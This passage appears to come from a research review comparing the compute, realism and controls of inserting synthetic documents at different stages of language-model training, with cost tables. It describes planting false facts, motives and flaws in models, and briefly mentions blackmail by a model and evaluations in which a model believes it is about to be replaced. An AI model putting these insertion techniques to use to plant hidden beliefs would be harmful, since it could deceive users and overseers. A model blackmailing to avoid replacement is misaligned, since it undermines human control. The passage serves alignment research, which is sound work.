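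The number of copies, their wording and their timing are also difficult to change once a run has started. Wei and colleagues had to train another 1B model and another 8B model to test paraphrases of the biographies and test questions instead of exact copies. This took about 8,750 A100 hours. At high repetition, the 8B model trained on paraphrases was better at giving a person's details from the name alone, but paraphrased test questions did not help it answer the originals. Their six models with different insertion periods took about 6,800 more hours.

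Adjusting the dose automatically, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did, avoids part of this problem but gives up a fixed number of exposures.

Researchers with limited compute may also have to change settings they would rather keep. When Chang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a constant learning rate, they lacked the compute for the original batch size and used a much smaller one. The three checkpoints in that experiment are still comparable with each other, but any difference from the main runs could come from the learning rate, the batch size or both.

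### Effects from the rest of the training data

Inserted documents can affect each other and related knowledge. WinoGrande questions come in nearly identical pairs with different answers. When Wei and colleagues inserted only one question from each pair, the models did worse on the other question than on completely unseen ones, presumably because they had learned to connect the shared wording with the inserted answer. A researcher who plants a false baking temperature for one cake could likewise change the temperatures the model gives for similar cakes. Planting more facts makes such effects harder to trace.

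A model can also learn part of the answer from ordinary text. Wei and colleagues found that even their standard models could sometimes give a fictional person's nationality from the name, because they had learned from the web which names go with which countries. Ordinary text could not help with the identification numbers, which were random. Making invented people realistic makes some of their details guessable, so researchers should test each kind of detail separately.

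Later training can then weaken what the model has learned, as it weakened the effect of the constitutional documents on blackmail. A researcher who needs a reliable flaw in the finished assistant might spend compute on the whole process and end up with a model that rarely shows the flaw.

### Models that are affordable but too small

Many interesting behaviours require abilities that models trained with little compute lack. Wei and colleagues tested their standard models on MMLU, where each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

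| *Hubble* model | MMLU score | Estimated price of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, 100 billion tokens | 24.9% | $1,400–$1,800 |
| 1B, 500 billion tokens | 25.7% | $6,900–$8,900 |
| 8B, 100 billion tokens | 28.0% | $9,600–$12,000 |
| 8B, 500 billion tokens | 53.9% | $48,000–$62,000 |

Only the most expensive model did much better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. The other models did learn something, since they memorised many of the inserted texts, but they would be a poor choice for testing whether a planted motive changes a model's plans. The dispatch experiment had a similar limit, since the charter documents never affected the behaviour of its 4-billion-parameter model.

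Better ordinary text can reduce the compute needed to train a capable model. Wei and colleagues trained their *Hubble* models on a random sample from a pool of filtered web documents. They cite a 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained on only the highest-rated documents from that pool, that scored 42.2% on MMLU after 138 billion tokens. It used only slightly more compute than the *Hubble* 8B model that scored 28.0%. Researchers who train from scratch can therefore gain a lot by selecting better web text before training for longer.

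Starting from a published checkpoint takes even less compute, because someone else has already done most of the training. But researchers cannot change anything that happened before that checkpoint, and they may be unable to check the earlier training data unless the developer published it.

### What researchers gain

In return, researchers get a comparison model that has had the same training apart from the inserted documents. Researchers who insert documents into a finished assistant can also make a control, often for a few dollars, by training another copy on ordinary text. But only models that differ before post-training, and then go through the same later training, can show how the documents change what a model learns from post-training.

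In a fully open training run, researchers know how many times each text appeared in the training data. With a commercial assistant, they can count only the copies in their own fine-tuning data. That count may be enough for an invented government, but not for an idea that could also have appeared in the assistant's earlier training data.

The extra text need not harm the model's general abilities. Earlier research had found significant damage when repeated text exceeded 3% of the corpus. Wei and colleagues kept it well below that level, and their perturbed models showed no general decline on standard benchmarks.

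The finished assistant may also have fewer side effects. For example, Nutter and colleagues measured lower reality drift after midtraining. A researcher testing how a model reasons about evidence has good reason to avoid a model that has trouble telling real things from invented ones.

### Why many researchers still insert after post-training

Practitioners mostly cite cost and convenience as reasons to fine-tune. Fine-tuning services let them train a large model with LoRA without managing a cluster. Training a 7B model on 20 million synthetic tokens, a common amount, costs about two dollars in GPU time. Full post-training, by contrast, involves several datasets and training methods, and many researchers think only a large company can reproduce a modern version.

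Outside researchers sometimes have to insert documents after post-training. OpenAI, for example, released its gpt-oss models without base models, so researchers cannot insert documents before post-training or learn a grafted update on the base weights.

Others care less about whether the model stores a fact naturally than about whether it uses the fact. Suppose an evaluation depends on the model believing a company is about to replace it. If the model can recall this when asked but ignores it during the task, the evaluation fails. Some practitioners therefore leave out the ordinary text and document tags that would keep the planted fact in the background. This can make the model act on the fact more often, but it also risks the overfitting and side effects that make post-hoc models unrealistic. These practitioners also accept some damage, such as lower benchmark scores or replies that trail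 off into random text.

Some researchers have also guessed that people may have tried both insertion points, found little difference, and not published the results. The later comparison by Nutter and colleagues supports this guess for belief in the planted content, but not for side effects. The insertion point may matter little to a researcher who needs only a model that has learned an invented fact. It is more likely to matter in research on whether a detection method works on naturally learned content, or on how a planted value influences later training.

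As a middle option, researchers without a commercial post-training system can train an open base model on synthetic documents, then use public instruction datasets to turn it into a simple assistant. This assistant will be less capable than the developer's own, but researchers can compare it fairly with a control trained the same way without the synthetic documents. If the developer has published the full post-training data and code, as Ai2 has for OLMo 3, researchers can follow the original recipe more closely.

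### Comparing the insertion points

The compute figures below are for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, except where noted, and exclude the control run. The realism column is a judgement of how closely each method imitates the way a model ordinarily learns, since no study has compared all six methods.

| Insertion point | Compute for each version | Time for each version | Realism | Control |
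|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the first token of pretraining | 5 × 10²¹ to 2.5 × 10²² operations, plus post-training | 5 to 25 days on 64 A100s, plus post-training | Highest if the content recurs throughout the run | Exact exposure counts and a full twin, but changes are very expensive and later training may erase the content |
| At a resumed checkpoint | About 4 × 10²⁰ for 2,500 steps, plus any remaining training | About 3 days on 8 A100s, plus any remaining training | High for the part repeated | Exact counts and timing, but no control over earlier training |
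| At midtraining | About 10¹⁹ for a short added stage, or 4 × 10²¹ to repeat OLMo 3's official stage, plus post-training | Hours to weeks, plus post-training | Fairly high, though a short stage may contain an unusually large share of planted text | Documents can influence later learning, but their final strength is hard to predict |
| On the base model, then grafted | About 10¹⁹ | Hours, with no new post-training | Intermediate | Adjustable strength and quick changes, but no effect on what the model learns in post-training |
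| Within post-training | About 16 H100 hours to repeat the preference stage of a 1B model | About 4 hours on 4 H100s | High for a quirk learned from preferences, lower for a fact | Quirk data mixed with ordinary examples, but researchers need the original data |
| After post-training | About 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | Minutes to hours | Lowest, especially without ordinary text | Easiest to adjust and stop at a chosen strength, but most prone to side effects |
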